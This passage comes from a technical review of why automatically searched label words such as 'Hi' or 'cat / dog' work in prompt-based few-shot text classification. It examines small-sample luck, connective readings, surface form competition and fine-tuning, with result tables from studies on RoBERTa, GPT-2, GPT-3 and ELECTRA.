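| SST-2, film reviews: positive / negative | 83.6% | irresistible / pathetic |
| MR, film reviews: positive / negative | 80.8% | epic / terrible |
| CR, customer reviews: positive / negative | 79.5% | fantastic / horrible |
| MPQA, short phrases: positive / negative | 67.6% | important / close |
| Subj, sentences: subjective / objective | 51.4% | everywhere / tragic |
| RTE, sentence pairs: entailment / not | 51.3% | Clearly / Yet |
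| QNLI, question and sentence: answer / no answer | 50.8% | Okay / Nonetheless |

The words are sensible in the first three rows and become stranger as accuracy falls. RTE is an exception, because "Clearly" and "Yet" suit their classes even though the hand-picked words did no better than guessing.

The pattern fits the small-sample view but doesn't prove it. Some of these tasks may lack a natural word for each class, and then even a search with unlimited data would return odd words. Accuracy can also be near 50 per cent because the model scores one of the two words higher for almost every text, even though the gap between the scores still helps predict the class.

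### The same search on different examples

Running a search again with new examples is a more direct test. In *PROMPTDA*, Chen and Shu (2022) did this five times for each of seven tasks, using RoBERTa-large and eight training examples per class. Their search shortlists words that are probable in the blank, tries combinations of three words per class, and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on the training examples.

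For the film reviews in SST-2, most of the words stayed sensible. "Terrible" appeared among the negative words in all five runs, and the positive words were always terms of praise, such as "brilliant", "fantastic" and "perfect". The results were quite different for Subj and CoLA:

| Run | Subj, objective | Subj, subjective | CoLA, grammatical | CoLA, not grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | epic, life, America | madness, not, wrong | it, wrong, correct | ridiculous, not, good |
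| 2 | life, history, significant | right, that, great | different, sad, interesting | complicated, hilarious, scary |
| 3 | what, real, interesting | me, good, great | wrong, interesting, important | insane, sad, crazy |
| 4 | fiction, interesting, America | wonderful, great, brilliant | all, good, important | bad, new, impossible |
| 5 | disturbing, terrifying, key | bad, not, nonsense | how, amazing, normal | true, him, me |

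A few words recur, such as "America" and "great" for Subj, but no word appears in all five runs. On CoLA, "good" stands for ungrammatical sentences in the first run and grammatical ones in the fourth, while "sad" changes from grammatical in the second run to ungrammatical in the third. The model and template were the same in every run, so a fixed preference in the model cannot explain these reversals.

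When several combinations have the same training accuracy, Chen and Shu also pick one at random. Such ties are likely with only 16 training examples. If the shortlist had 20 words per class, there would be 1,140 sets of three for each class and about 1.3 million combinations. About 20 of these would get all 16 examples right by chance.

Chen and Shu suggested that the words for Subj may reflect word similarity in the model that differs from human judgments of similarity. Their own list is evidence against this, because a stable measure of similarity should return many of the same words each time, whereas most of the words for Subj seem to depend on which 16 sentences the search received.

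More examples should make accidental word choices rarer. In *Evolutionary Verbalizer Search for Prompt-based Few Shot Text Classification*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at the words their search found for news topics with one example per class and with 16. Their program starts with 30 random verbalisers and repeatedly keeps, mixes and alters the most accurate ones. With one example, the top words for business news were "chemical", "cbs", "systemic", "committee" and "auditor". With 16, they were "company", "bank", "corruption", "billboard" and "taxpayer". A single article about a chemical firm could explain "chemical", and one article's subject has less influence when there are 16.

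Ling and colleagues also compared the label words PETAL chose automatically with the class names themselves, which require no search. The model received the same training examples either way, so the gap between the two columns for each sample size comes largely from the label words. The figures are percentages of texts classified correctly after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Class names, 1 example per class | PETAL, 1 example | Class names, 16 examples | PETAL, 16 examples |
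|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, 4 topics | 71.9 | 55.9 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| Yahoo, 10 topics | 49.3 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 89.1 | 65.7 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

With one example, the automatic words trail by between 16 and 26 points. With 16 examples, they are within about two points.

Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Topic Classification with Verbalizers*, show roughly how much data it takes to close the gap between automatic and hand-picked words. They ran PETAL on three samples at each size and used half of every sample for training. On DBpedia, with its 14 topics, a sample of 32 examples leaves about one training example per topic. At that size, accuracy was 79.2 per cent with automatic words and 91.7 with hand-picked ones. The standard deviation between samples was 8.0 points with automatic words and 1.6 with hand-picked ones. With 128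 examples, or four to five training examples per topic, accuracy was 95.8 per cent with automatic words and 96.7 with hand-picked ones.

The same study found that more label words per class help most when examples are scarce. On Yahoo, 50 words per class with 32 examples did about as well as three words with 64 examples. The small-sample view would predict this, because averaging over 50 words limits the harm from any one word picked by chance.

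These are topic and review datasets, where a search can find obvious words, so they don't show that a larger sample would have replaced "Hi" with "Yes". AutoPrompt returned "##found" and "Agency" for entailment despite using far more labelled data, so a small sample is a poor explanation for those words. A more likely explanation is that AutoPrompt selects words by their output embeddings.

How researchers filter the candidates can also change the words. For example, limiting PETAL to common words replaced "PLoS" with "scientists" at the top of its list for science. The model and the labelled examples were the same, so neither the model nor an unlucky sample explains the difference.

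### Choosing prompts with few examples

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how well one can choose a prompt using only a few labelled examples. They tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on recalling facts such as Dante's birthplace. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 prompt wordings and five labelled examples.

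They used two standard methods to choose a wording. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this, leaving out each example in turn. Minimum description length predicts each example from those before it. Both methods use the probability of the correct answer, which is more informative than counting right and wrong answers.

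The chosen prompts were only slightly better than random ones. They closed between 20 and 40 per cent of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and remained five to seven points below the best. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56 per cent of the time. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for a random choice. Perez and colleagues also raised the number of examples from five to 40 in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, but this brought no consistent improvement. Neither did more computation beyond a small amount.

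They also tested each model with the prompts chosen for other models. Prompts chosen with plenty of held-out data worked reasonably well on models of similar size, while those chosen with few examples transferred less well. Prompts chosen by minimum description length performed about the same across many model sizes, so they were not especially suited to the model used to choose them. This supports the claim that a prompt chosen from a small sample may reveal little about the model.

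The comparison with label words is imperfect. In these experiments, Perez and colleagues varied the wording around the blank without updating the models' weights. They also chose among about 12 prompts instead of thousands of combinations, so a prompt was less likely to score best by chance. Another of their experiments is closer to LM-BFF because they fine-tuned a model on 32 examples. They used the same two methods to choose among 16 combinations of training settings. The average score over eight tasks was 73.0 for cross-validation and 73.4 for minimum description length, compared with 73.9 for a random choice and 77.2 for the best settings.

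### What luck leaves unexplained

The main objection to this view is that researchers measure final accuracy on texts that the search never saw. A meaningless pair of label words that got 27 of 32 training examples right by luck should fall back to about 50 per cent on new texts. Words from LM-BFF's search averaged 75.6 per cent on SNLI after fine-tuning, compared with 33.8 per cent for always choosing the most common class. The test set has 9,842 sentence pairs, so the standard error from the choice of test pairs is about 0.4 points. Luck in the search can explain why one odd word beat another, but it can't explain why classifiers with odd words work on new texts.

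On Subj, Chen and Shu found very different words in each run, yet accuracy on the test set averaged 86.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Evidently many sets of words work, and the sample determines which one the search returns. Their method also trains the model on every example three times, once with each label word, so the accuracy may not be due to the words alone. The method did not succeed on CoLA, where accuracy averaged 55.9 per cent, below the 69.1 per cent for always answering "grammatical".

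Fine-tuning could make an accidental choice of words work, so scores from before fine-tuning are a cleaner test of the words themselves. Wang and colleagues found that LM-BFF's words scored 41.6 per cent on MNLI's test set without fine-tuning, compared with 32.7 per cent for always choosing the most common class. The words had probably scored much higher on their 48 training examples to reach the final 100 candidates, so part of that earlier score was luck. But their lead of about nine points on the test set suggests that the search also found a real, if weak, link between the words and the classes.

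Chance also had a limited effect on the choice of words, since the shortlist for entailment held only the most probable 0.2 per cent of RoBERTa's vocabulary. The shortlisting step doesn't compare classes, so a word can't get onto the list through an accidental match with the labels. A different sample might have moved "Hi" up or down the list, but the model must already have given it a fairly high probability as a word between two sentences.

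## The view that the words make sense in their place in the sentence

RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in text, not to name classes. On this view, an odd label word, such as "Hi" for entailment, is one that writers do put in that position. It looks odd only because people see it in a list of results, without the surrounding sentences, and tend to read it as a name for its class, which it describes poorly.

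For Subj, the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the search by Gao and colleagues returned "tragic" and "horrifying" for the objective class. These words make sense in the template, though they are absurd as names for objectivity. Subj's objective sentences come from film plot summaries, and the template adds "This is ____." The result can be ordinary English, such as "A detective finds his brother's body. This is tragic."

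### Putting the words back

For tasks with two sentences, the blank usually falls between them, where English often has a connective such as "so" or "but". In their hand-written template for SNLI, MNLI and RTE, Gao and colleagues replaced the first sentence's full stop with a question mark and began the second with a lowercase letter, so the result looked like running text.

The table continues an invented first sentence, "A man is playing a guitar on stage?", with words that the search found.

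| Class and task | Continuation | What the word usually does |
|---|---|---|
| entailment, SNLI | Alright, the man is making music. | accepts what came before |
| entailment, RTE | Clearly, the man is making music. | introduces a conclusion |
| neutral, MNLI | Plus, the man is famous. | adds something new |
| contradiction, SNLI | Except, the man is asleep. | takes back part of what came before |
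| contradiction, MNLI | Otherwise, the man is asleep. | introduces what holds if the first part is false |
| not entailment, RTE | Yet, the man is asleep. | marks a contrast |

All six words suit their classes, though "Except" and "Yet" would read better after a full stop. The search's second and third choices for RTE were "Accordingly / meanwhile" and "So / Meanwhile". These also fit, since "so" introduces a consequence and "meanwhile" a separate event.

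Other connectives fit badly. For paraphrases in MRPC, the search returned "Rather" and "Instead", which usually introduce a replacement for what came before, not a restatement of it.

One can invent a reason for "Hi" in "A man is playing a guitar on stage? Hi, the man is making music.", even though this is not ordinary English. On web forums, a post often has a title such as "Printer not working", followed by "Hi, my printer has stopped working". The sentence after "Hi" repeats the title, so the title entails it. But a greeting can also open a new topic, which would suit the neutral class. If the search had chosen "Hi" for neutral pairs, that explanation would have seemed just as good.

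The label word for neutral pairs, "Watch", reads as an instruction to look at something. The first sentence in each SNLI pair is a photo caption, and T5's top phrase for the neutral class was "In this video", so both may reflect text that accompanies pictures. This doesn't explain why they stand for the neutral class in particular, because all three classes use the same kind of caption.

"Me", the label word for duplicate questions, suggests "me too", but the template puts a comma right after it, so the result has no ordinary reading: "How do I learn French? Me, what is the best way to learn French?"

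A blind test would show how much of the fit is hindsight. Readers would see the three words of a combination in random order and match them to the classes. Readers who guessed at random would get all three right one time in six. Most people could probably match "Except" to its class, but it is much less clear that they could match "Hi" and "Watch".

### Moving the blank

If a label word works because of its place in the sentence, moving the blank should lower accuracy. Gao and colleagues moved the blank in templates for SNLI, using the hand-picked label words "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with each template.

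| Template | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| first sentence? ____, second sentence | 77.2% | 3.7 |
| first sentence. ____, second sentence | 76.2% | 3.3 |
| first sentence? ____ second sentence | 74.9% | 3.0 |
| first sentence, second sentence, then ____ | 65.8% | 2.4 |
| second sentence? ____, first sentence | 62.9% | 4.1 |

Putting the blank at the end lowers accuracy by 11 points, which supports the view. The last row is harder to explain, because accuracy falls by 14 points even though "A man is making music? Yes, a man is playing a guitar on stage." is a natural question and answer, arguably more natural than the original order. A person's sense of what reads well therefore doesn't reliably predict what works in the model, at least after fine-tuning.

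### When word probabilities are enough

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) formalised the idea that classification is a form of sentence completion. They studied models that predict the next word. After a favourable film review, ":)" is more likely to come next than ":(", so comparing the two probabilities classifies the review. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes words such as "good" and "boring" more likely, and these also indicate the class.

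Let $p^*_s(w)$ be the true probability that word $w$ comes after text $s$. The classifier gives every word a weight $v(w)$ and computes

$$f(s) = \sum_w v(w)\, p^*_s(w)$$

The sign of the total determines the class. Comparing two label words is the special case where one word has weight 1, the other has weight −1, and all other words have 0.

Saunshi and colleagues' result assumes that a weighted sum of the true word probabilities is enough to solve the task. They call a task $(\tau, B)$-natural if some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in size, brings the average classification loss down to $\tau$ or less. The loss can be the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(s))$, where $f(s)$ is the weighted sum and $y$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class.

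A real model only approximates those probabilities. If its cross-entropy on next-word prediction is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, then the best weights on the model's own probabilities give a loss of at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how well the training text covers the task. If the task's texts made up one per cent of the training text, in the same proportions as in the task, $\gamma$ would be 0.01.

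The proof has three steps:

1. The hinge loss changes no faster than the total $f(s)$, so a small error in the total means a small error in the loss.
2. The average squared error on the task's texts is at most $1/\gamma$ times the average over all the training text. In the worst case, the model makes all its mistakes on the task.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the error in any such total when the cross-entropy is close to its minimum.

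Saunshi and colleagues interpret $B$ by dividing the vocabulary into indicative words, which reveal the class by themselves, and irrelevant words such as "very", which add nothing to the text before them. If the indicative words together have probability $\alpha$, then $B$ is about $1/\alpha$. The guarantee is therefore tighter for tasks with many common indicative words.

The guarantee shows which conditions help, but it is too weak in practice to predict accuracy. Suppose indicative words take up 10 per cent of the probability, so $B$ is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.01. The model's cross-entropy would then have to be within 0.0000005 of the minimum to keep the second term below 0.1. For a less accurate model, the bound on the hinge loss soon exceeds 1, which a classifier can achieve by always outputting zero.

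The paper also tests the idea on a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, keeping the model's weights fixed and training simple classifiers on different parts of its output. SST is the film-review task, and the figures are percentages of texts classified correctly.

| Input to the classifier | SST | SST with "This movie is" | AG News | AG News with "This article is about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
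| The model's final vector (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one word per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| 768 random mixtures of all word probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |

A few sensible words give most of the accuracy, as the completion view predicts. But with the added phrase, random mixtures of the whole vocabulary score within three points of ":)" and ":(" on film reviews, so information about the class must be spread across many words, including some with no obvious connection to it. The definition of a natural task allows for this because it doesn't require the weighted words to make sense.

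Saunshi and colleagues left guarantees for BERT to future work. The three steps don't seem to depend on the predicted word coming last, so a similar argument should hold for a blank in the middle of a text. However, if RoBERTa's training text contained almost nothing like two SNLI sentences joined by a question mark, a blank and a comma, $\gamma$ would be close to zero and the formula would guarantee nothing. The theorem also covers only models with fixed weights, so it cannot explain accuracy that comes from fine-tuning.

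On CoLA, the grammar task, prompt-based fine-tuning with hand-picked words scored 9.3, while fine-tuning with a new layer scored 33.9, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Gao and colleagues suggested that the prompt-based method did worse because ungrammatical sentences are unlike the text the model learned from.

### Why a sensible word can lose

A word's score depends on more than how well it suits the text. Common words score higher than rare ones in almost any context. Words with similar meanings also compete, since probabilities must add up to 1. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the best option, but a language model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is not on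 the list, so "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath".

Competition from synonyms such as "excellent" affects the score of a label word such as "great" during the model's original training. If writers express praise with twenty different adjectives and criticism with two, each word of praise fills the blank less often, and the model learns a lower score for it. During classification, "excellent" doesn't directly lower the score of "great", because the classifier compares only the label words.

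A sensible pair of words can therefore respond strongly to the class and still classify badly. These scores are invented:

| Word | Score, entailing pair | Score, contradicting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 7 |
| No | 5 | 6 |
| Hi | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Worse | 3.9 | 4.1 |

"Yes" scores higher than "No" for both sentence pairs, so the classifier always answers "entailment", even though the gap shrinks from four points to one. The scores of "Hi" and "Worse" barely change with the class, but they start from the same level, so the classifier gets both pairs right. LM-BFF's search selects by accuracy, so it would keep "Hi / Worse" and discard "Yes / No". The search could choose an odd word because its usual score happens to match those of its partners.

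Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that removes this imbalance. They divide the probability of an answer $y$ after the full text $x$ by its probability after a short phrase that gives only the setting:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For "The bar closed because", the short phrase is just "because". An answer is now scored by how much the text raises its probability, so a word that is likely everywhere no longer has an advantage. The table shows the accuracy of four sizes of GPT-3 without any training on the tasks.

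| Parameters | SST-2, raw | SST-2, corrected | RTE, raw | RTE, corrected | TREC, raw | TREC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 53.7 | 72.3 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 29.4 | 57.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 54.5 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 48.7 | 30.2 | 61.6 |
| 13 billion | 69.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 54.9 | 34.0 | 32.4 |
| 175 billion | 63.6 | 71.4 | 56.0 | 64.3 | 47.2 | 58.4 |

On film reviews, the correction adds between 8 and 26 points, so much of the raw error came from differences in the words' usual levels rather than a failure to respond to the review. On RTE, the kind of task where odd label words are common, the gains are smaller and one model gets worse, so these differences are probably only part of the problem there.

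The correction removes the effects of rarity and competition together, so these gains don't show which matters more. To isolate competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test called COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect. The usual version compares how likely "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" are after "The bar closed because". They compared how likely "the bar closed" was after each cause. Both options are then scored on the same words, which removes the competition.

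They concluded that competition was the main reason raw probabilities performed poorly, but their figures support this only weakly. Reversing the test raised raw accuracy in four of eight models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The largest model's accuracy was 85.2 per cent with raw probabilities, 83.6 with the reversed test and 89.2 with the correction. They attributed the shortfall partly to the reversed version's less natural phrasing.

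*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from other words cannot change the prediction if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If two answers have 60 and 35 per cent, for example, the remaining 5 per cent can't reverse their order. Label words often have a combined probability below one per cent, so competition could still change the prediction.

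### What readable prompts have in common

If uneven starting levels cause errors, a prompt could help just by evening them out. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, found signs of this in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). Their method, FluentPrompt, keeps the label words fixed and searches for a few tokens to put before the input. It resembles AutoPrompt, but it adds random noise to find more varied prompts, and it penalizes text to which the model assigns a low probability.

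With no added prompt, GPT-2 classified 66.5 per cent of film reviews correctly. With the fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining* in front of each review, it reached 87.5 per cent. A similar search without the penalty found a string of nonsense that reached 87.6 per cent. High accuracy therefore didn't require nonsense, and the search returned it because nothing in its criteria favoured readable text. The same could be true of some odd label words, since LM-BFF's search has no test of how well a word reads other than its probability in the blank.

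Shi and colleagues measured how evenly the model divided probability between the label words when the input was neutral, such as "This is a movie review". Prompts that produced a more even split tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between evenness and accuracy, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.61 for SST-2, 0.75 for Amazon reviews and 0.43 for AG News. This may explain why the prompt "disappointing" reached 84.4 per cent accuracy on film reviews. If the model leans towards "positive" regardless of the review, starting with a negative word could make the split more even.

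They also found that good prompts mention the subject of the task. The ten best prompts for film reviews, together with continuations written by GPT-3, contained an average of 23.4 words from a short list that included "movie" and "director", compared with 1.3 for random sentences. Almost any prompt about films would score higher than random sentences on this measure, so the comparison doesn't show that the better film prompts are more on topic than the worse ones.

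A stronger test used these two properties to find new prompts without any labels. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 88.2 per cent on SST-2, from 75.8 to 85.3 on Amazon and from 49.7 to 68.0 on AG News. Holtzman and colleagues' correction reached 85.6, 76.2 and 64.1 on the same tasks. Evenness and topic together evidently help, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

These results concern prompts, not label words, and they leave out the tasks with the oddest words. Shi and colleagues dropped RTE after an early trial in which a related method that tunes vectors instead of words reached only 57.4 per cent, compared with 52.1 for random guessing.

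### Counting words in the training text

The connective reading makes a claim about RoBERTa's training text, and researchers could check it by counting. They would collect neighbouring sentences in which the second begins with a candidate word and a comma, remove that word, and have people or a separate classifier label each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For each word $w$ and class $y$, they could then compute

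$$r_y(w) = \log \frac{n_y(w)/n_y}{n_{\text{other}}(w)/n_{\text{other}}}$$

where $n_y(w)$ is the number of pairs in class $y$ joined by $w$, $n_y$ is the number of all neighbouring pairs in that class, and the lower half of the fraction does the same for the other classes. If "Except" joined 40 of 10,000 contradicting pairs and 5 of 10,000 others, its value for contradiction would be $\log 8$, or about 2.1. This is close to PETAL's likelihood ratio, with counts from real text in place of the model's probabilities.

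Researchers would need to publish the counts before looking at the search results, and compare the counts with words from many runs, because a single run depends partly on its sample. They should also compare the counts with the model's scores before fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov (2022) traced BERT's prompted predictions back to its training text in *ORCA*. Their method looks for passages that influenced a prediction, whereas counting would test whether a word's ordinary use predicts its class.

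Entailment would be the hardest class to count, because writers seldom follow a sentence with one that it already implies. Most examples could therefore come from a few unusual kinds of page, possibly including forum posts that repeat their titles. If such posts explain why "Hi" works as a label word, then "Hi" and "Hello" should both appear between entailing sentences far more often than their overall frequency suggests. If neither does, the connective reading could still account for "Except" and "Otherwise", but "Hi" would need another explanation.

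## The view that fine-tuning can teach almost any label word

LM-BFF's search ends by fine-tuning RoBERTa on labelled examples. On this view, that training can turn almost any word, including "Hi", into a code for a class, much as a person can learn to press a red button for "true". A word's meaning still matters, mainly because the model needs fewer examples to learn a suitable word.

If this view is right, arbitrary words should perform worse than sensible ones with few training examples and catch up as the number grows. Several groups have tested this by deliberately using bad label words.

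### Cat and dog

Gao and colleagues ran a small experiment on the film reviews in SST-2. They kept the template "It was ____.", changed the label words, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class. The figures are averages and standard deviations over five sets of training examples.

| Label words (positive / negative) | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% | 0.9 |
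| good / bad | 92.5% | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5% | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2% | 6.9 |
| none (new layer) | 81.4% | 3.8 |

Averaged over both orders, the animal words keep about two-thirds of the 11-point lead that "great / terrible" has over a new layer, so most of that lead doesn't depend on what the label words mean. It may come from the template, or from starting with existing output embeddings instead of random numbers.

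In a footnote, Gao and colleagues joked that it was unclear why RoBERTa rates "cat" as more positive than "dog", and that they tended to disagree. A frozen model could separate the two words if their output embeddings happened to line up differently with sentiment, but these figures don't establish that RoBERTa has any such preference. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, divides the gap between two averages by its standard error:

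$$t = \frac{91.5 - 86.2}{\sqrt{1.4^2/5 + 5.4^2/5}} \approx \frac{5.3}{2.5} \approx 2.1$$

If the order of the words made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in eleven experiments (p ≈ 0.09, with about 4.5 degrees of freedom). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 12-point advantage for "cat / dog" to a 1-point advantage for "dog / cat". A single bad run could account for nearly half the gap, since four runs at 88.6 per cent and one at 76.5 would produce the published figures for "dog / cat".

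If both orders used the same five draws, a paired test would be better, because it compares the orders draw by draw and so removes the variation between easy and hard draws. But the paper does not give the result for each draw, which this test needs. The published figures allow a paired p-value anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16, depending on how strongly the two sets of results are correlated, so the preference for "cat" may well be noise.

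Reversing "great" and "terrible" lowers accuracy by 9.5 points, a drop that is less likely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.04). Gao and colleagues also rotated the label words for SNLI, so that "Maybe" stood for entailment, "No" for neutral and "Yes" for contradiction. Accuracy fell from 77.2 to 60.6 per cent, still 12 points higher than with a new layer.

They concluded that the better the label words match the classes, the higher the accuracy. The results for the reversed and rotated words support this, but the top three rows of the table provide little support because they are only 1.2 points apart.

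### Meaningless words and the amount of training data

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset. They compared adding a new layer, using a prompt with ordinary label words, and using the same prompt with a "null verbaliser", which replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. For each level of accuracy, they calculated how many more examples one method needed than another, then averaged these differences.

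| Task | Examples saved by ordinary words, compared with a new layer | Examples saved by first names, compared with a new layer | Examples saved by ordinary words, compared with first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 | 3,355 | 150 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 | 299 |
| RTE | 282 | −122 | 404 |
| CB (a small three-class inference task) | 90 | 12 | 78 |

On MNLI, first names keep 96 per cent of the saving, and the remaining advantage of ordinary words is smaller than its standard deviation of 252 examples. On CB, which has only 250 examples, first names lose most of the saving. On RTE, they do worse than a new layer. Le Scao and Rush concluded that, with enough data, the model adapts to the names and still benefits from the template.

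Their method probably makes the names look slightly better than they are. They plotted the best of four runs at each amount of data, which hides bad runs, and the cat and dog experiment suggests that bad runs are more common with unsuitable words. An average measured in examples also gives little weight to the earliest stage of training. Needing 50 extra examples matters a lot to someone who has only 50, but it is small next to a saving of 3,500.

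Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, looked more closely at this early stage. They trained two models on between 4 and 256 examples from RTE. One was ALBERT, a masked language model with 235 million parameters. The other was T0, a three-billion-parameter model already trained to follow written prompts for dozens of other tasks.

| Kind of label words | Example (entailment / not entailment) | Result |
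|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | yes / no | fastest learning |
| Similar in meaning | agree / disagree | slower, with a large gap that closed only at 256 examples |
| Arbitrary | cat / dog | much slower, with many pairs struggling to reach 60 per cent at 64 examples |
| Reversed | no / yes | much slower, with ALBERT's median 22.2 points below "yes / no" at 32 examples |

Webson and Pavlick found no consistent difference among the types of arbitrary pairs they tested, which included first names, very common words, and words with similar or dissimilar meanings. Label words mattered far more than the wording of the template. Models often did much better with an irrelevant question (whether the paragraph starts with "the") and the labels "yes" and "no" than with a sensible question and the labels "cat" and "dog".

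The slow progress with "agree" and "disagree" shows that a word's head start depends on more than its meaning. The template contained the question "Are we justified in saying that ...?", and people answer such questions with "yes" far more often than with "agree". How writers use a word in that position may matter more than its definition.

Using "cat" and "dog" as label words lowers accuracy only slightly on film reviews but leaves the models close to guessing on RTE, even with more examples. The two tests used different models, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. RoBERTa separates good reviews from bad ones fairly well before any fine-tuning, so the examples mainly have to teach it new words for a distinction it already makes. On RTE, even hand-picked words start at about 51 per cent, so fine-tuning also has to improve the model's ability to tell the classes apart.

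Schick and colleagues included random words as a control in their tests of PETAL. They drew ten words per class from the 10,000 most common words in the task's texts and trained with 50 labelled examples in total. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | New layer | Random words | Hand-picked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, 4 topics | 82.1 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| Yelp, 5 star ratings | 44.8 | 49.3 | 60.0 |
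| MNLI, 3 classes | 45.6 | 49.2 | 63.9 |
| Yahoo, 10 topics | 52.5 | 47.0 | 66.2 |

Random label words scored higher than a new layer on three of the four tasks, but Schick and colleagues suspected that the words' small average lead came from the unlabelled texts that PET also uses. Random words scored three points lower than hand-picked ones on AG's News and 11 to 19 points lower on the other tasks. With 50 examples, then, fine-tuning makes up for a poor choice of words only on the easiest task.

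An even stricter control uses tokens that did not appear in pretraining. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel, 2023; a different Gao from LM-BFF's) fine-tuned models on descriptions of the classes instead of labelled texts. The descriptions of business news included the word "finance" and a dictionary definition of business, and those of bad reviews included sentences such as "It was terrible."

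They then repeated the training with two kinds of unsuitable label words. In one version, they added new tokens with random embeddings to the vocabulary. In the other, they shuffled the sensible words so that each stood for the wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, averaged over 14 templates.

| Training and label words | Nine datasets | SST-2 | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
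| No training, sensible words | 58.8 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| Trained, sensible words | 77.7 | 91.3 | 79.4 |
| Trained, new random tokens | 73.4 | 84.1 | 75.2 |
| Trained, mismatched words | 65.4 | 78.1 | 66.4 |
| Trained, new layer and no template | 71.5 | 86.6 | 77.8 |

Meaningless tokens lowered scores by about four points on average, and mismatched words by about twelve. On AG's News, the model trained with mismatched words did slightly worse than an untrained model with sensible ones. Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel froze half of the model's layers and used a learning rate one-twentieth of Le Scao and Rush's, which probably made mismatched words harder to correct.

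### Why reversed words tend to do worse than arbitrary ones

Swapping two label words is the same as keeping them and swapping every label in the training data. Fine-tuning with "terrible / great" trains the model to fill the blank with "terrible" after favourable reviews, which contradicts what it learned from ordinary text.

Suppose that, before training, "great" scores three points higher than "terrible" after a certain favourable review, while "cat" and "dog" score the same as each other. A softmax over the two label words then gives these starting points:

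| Label words (positive / negative) | Lead of the correct word | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 3 | 95% |
| cat / dog | 0 | 50% |
| terrible / great | −3 | 5% |

With reversed words, training has to remove a three-point deficit just to reach the starting point of arbitrary words. On SST-2, "great" and "terrible" classify 83.6 per cent of reviews correctly before training, so the reversed pair must classify about 16.4 per cent correctly. Fine-tuning on 32 examples raised the reversed pair to 83.2 per cent, a gain of 67 points, compared with nine for the sensible pair. The reversed pair still finished lower because it started so far behind.

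This explanation could hold on RTE even if "yes / no" and "no / yes" both start at about 50 per cent accuracy, which would seem to give neither order an advantage. A model that favours "yes" for almost every pair will be right about half the time, even if its scores contain a useful signal. A few examples could remove that constant preference, and the remaining signal would then help with "yes / no" and hurt with "no / yes". Webson and Pavlick's 22-point gap suggests that such a signal exists, but confirming it would require the untrained scores.

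Reversed label words do not always perform worst. Li, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner*, repeated the film-review experiment with two models of similar size, RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base. ELECTRA learned to detect replaced words instead of filling blanks. In its training, a small helper model swaps some tokens in a text for plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA classifies every token as original or replaced. To classify a review, Li and colleagues added both label words, as in "It was great terrible", and chose the class whose word ELECTRA rated more likely to be original. They also tried putting the label words before the review.

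| Label words (positive / negative) | RoBERTa, after the review | ELECTRA, after the review | RoBERTa, before the review | ELECTRA, before the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 88.6 | 91.4 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| dog / cat | 85.2 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| terrible / great | 82.4 | 89.2 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
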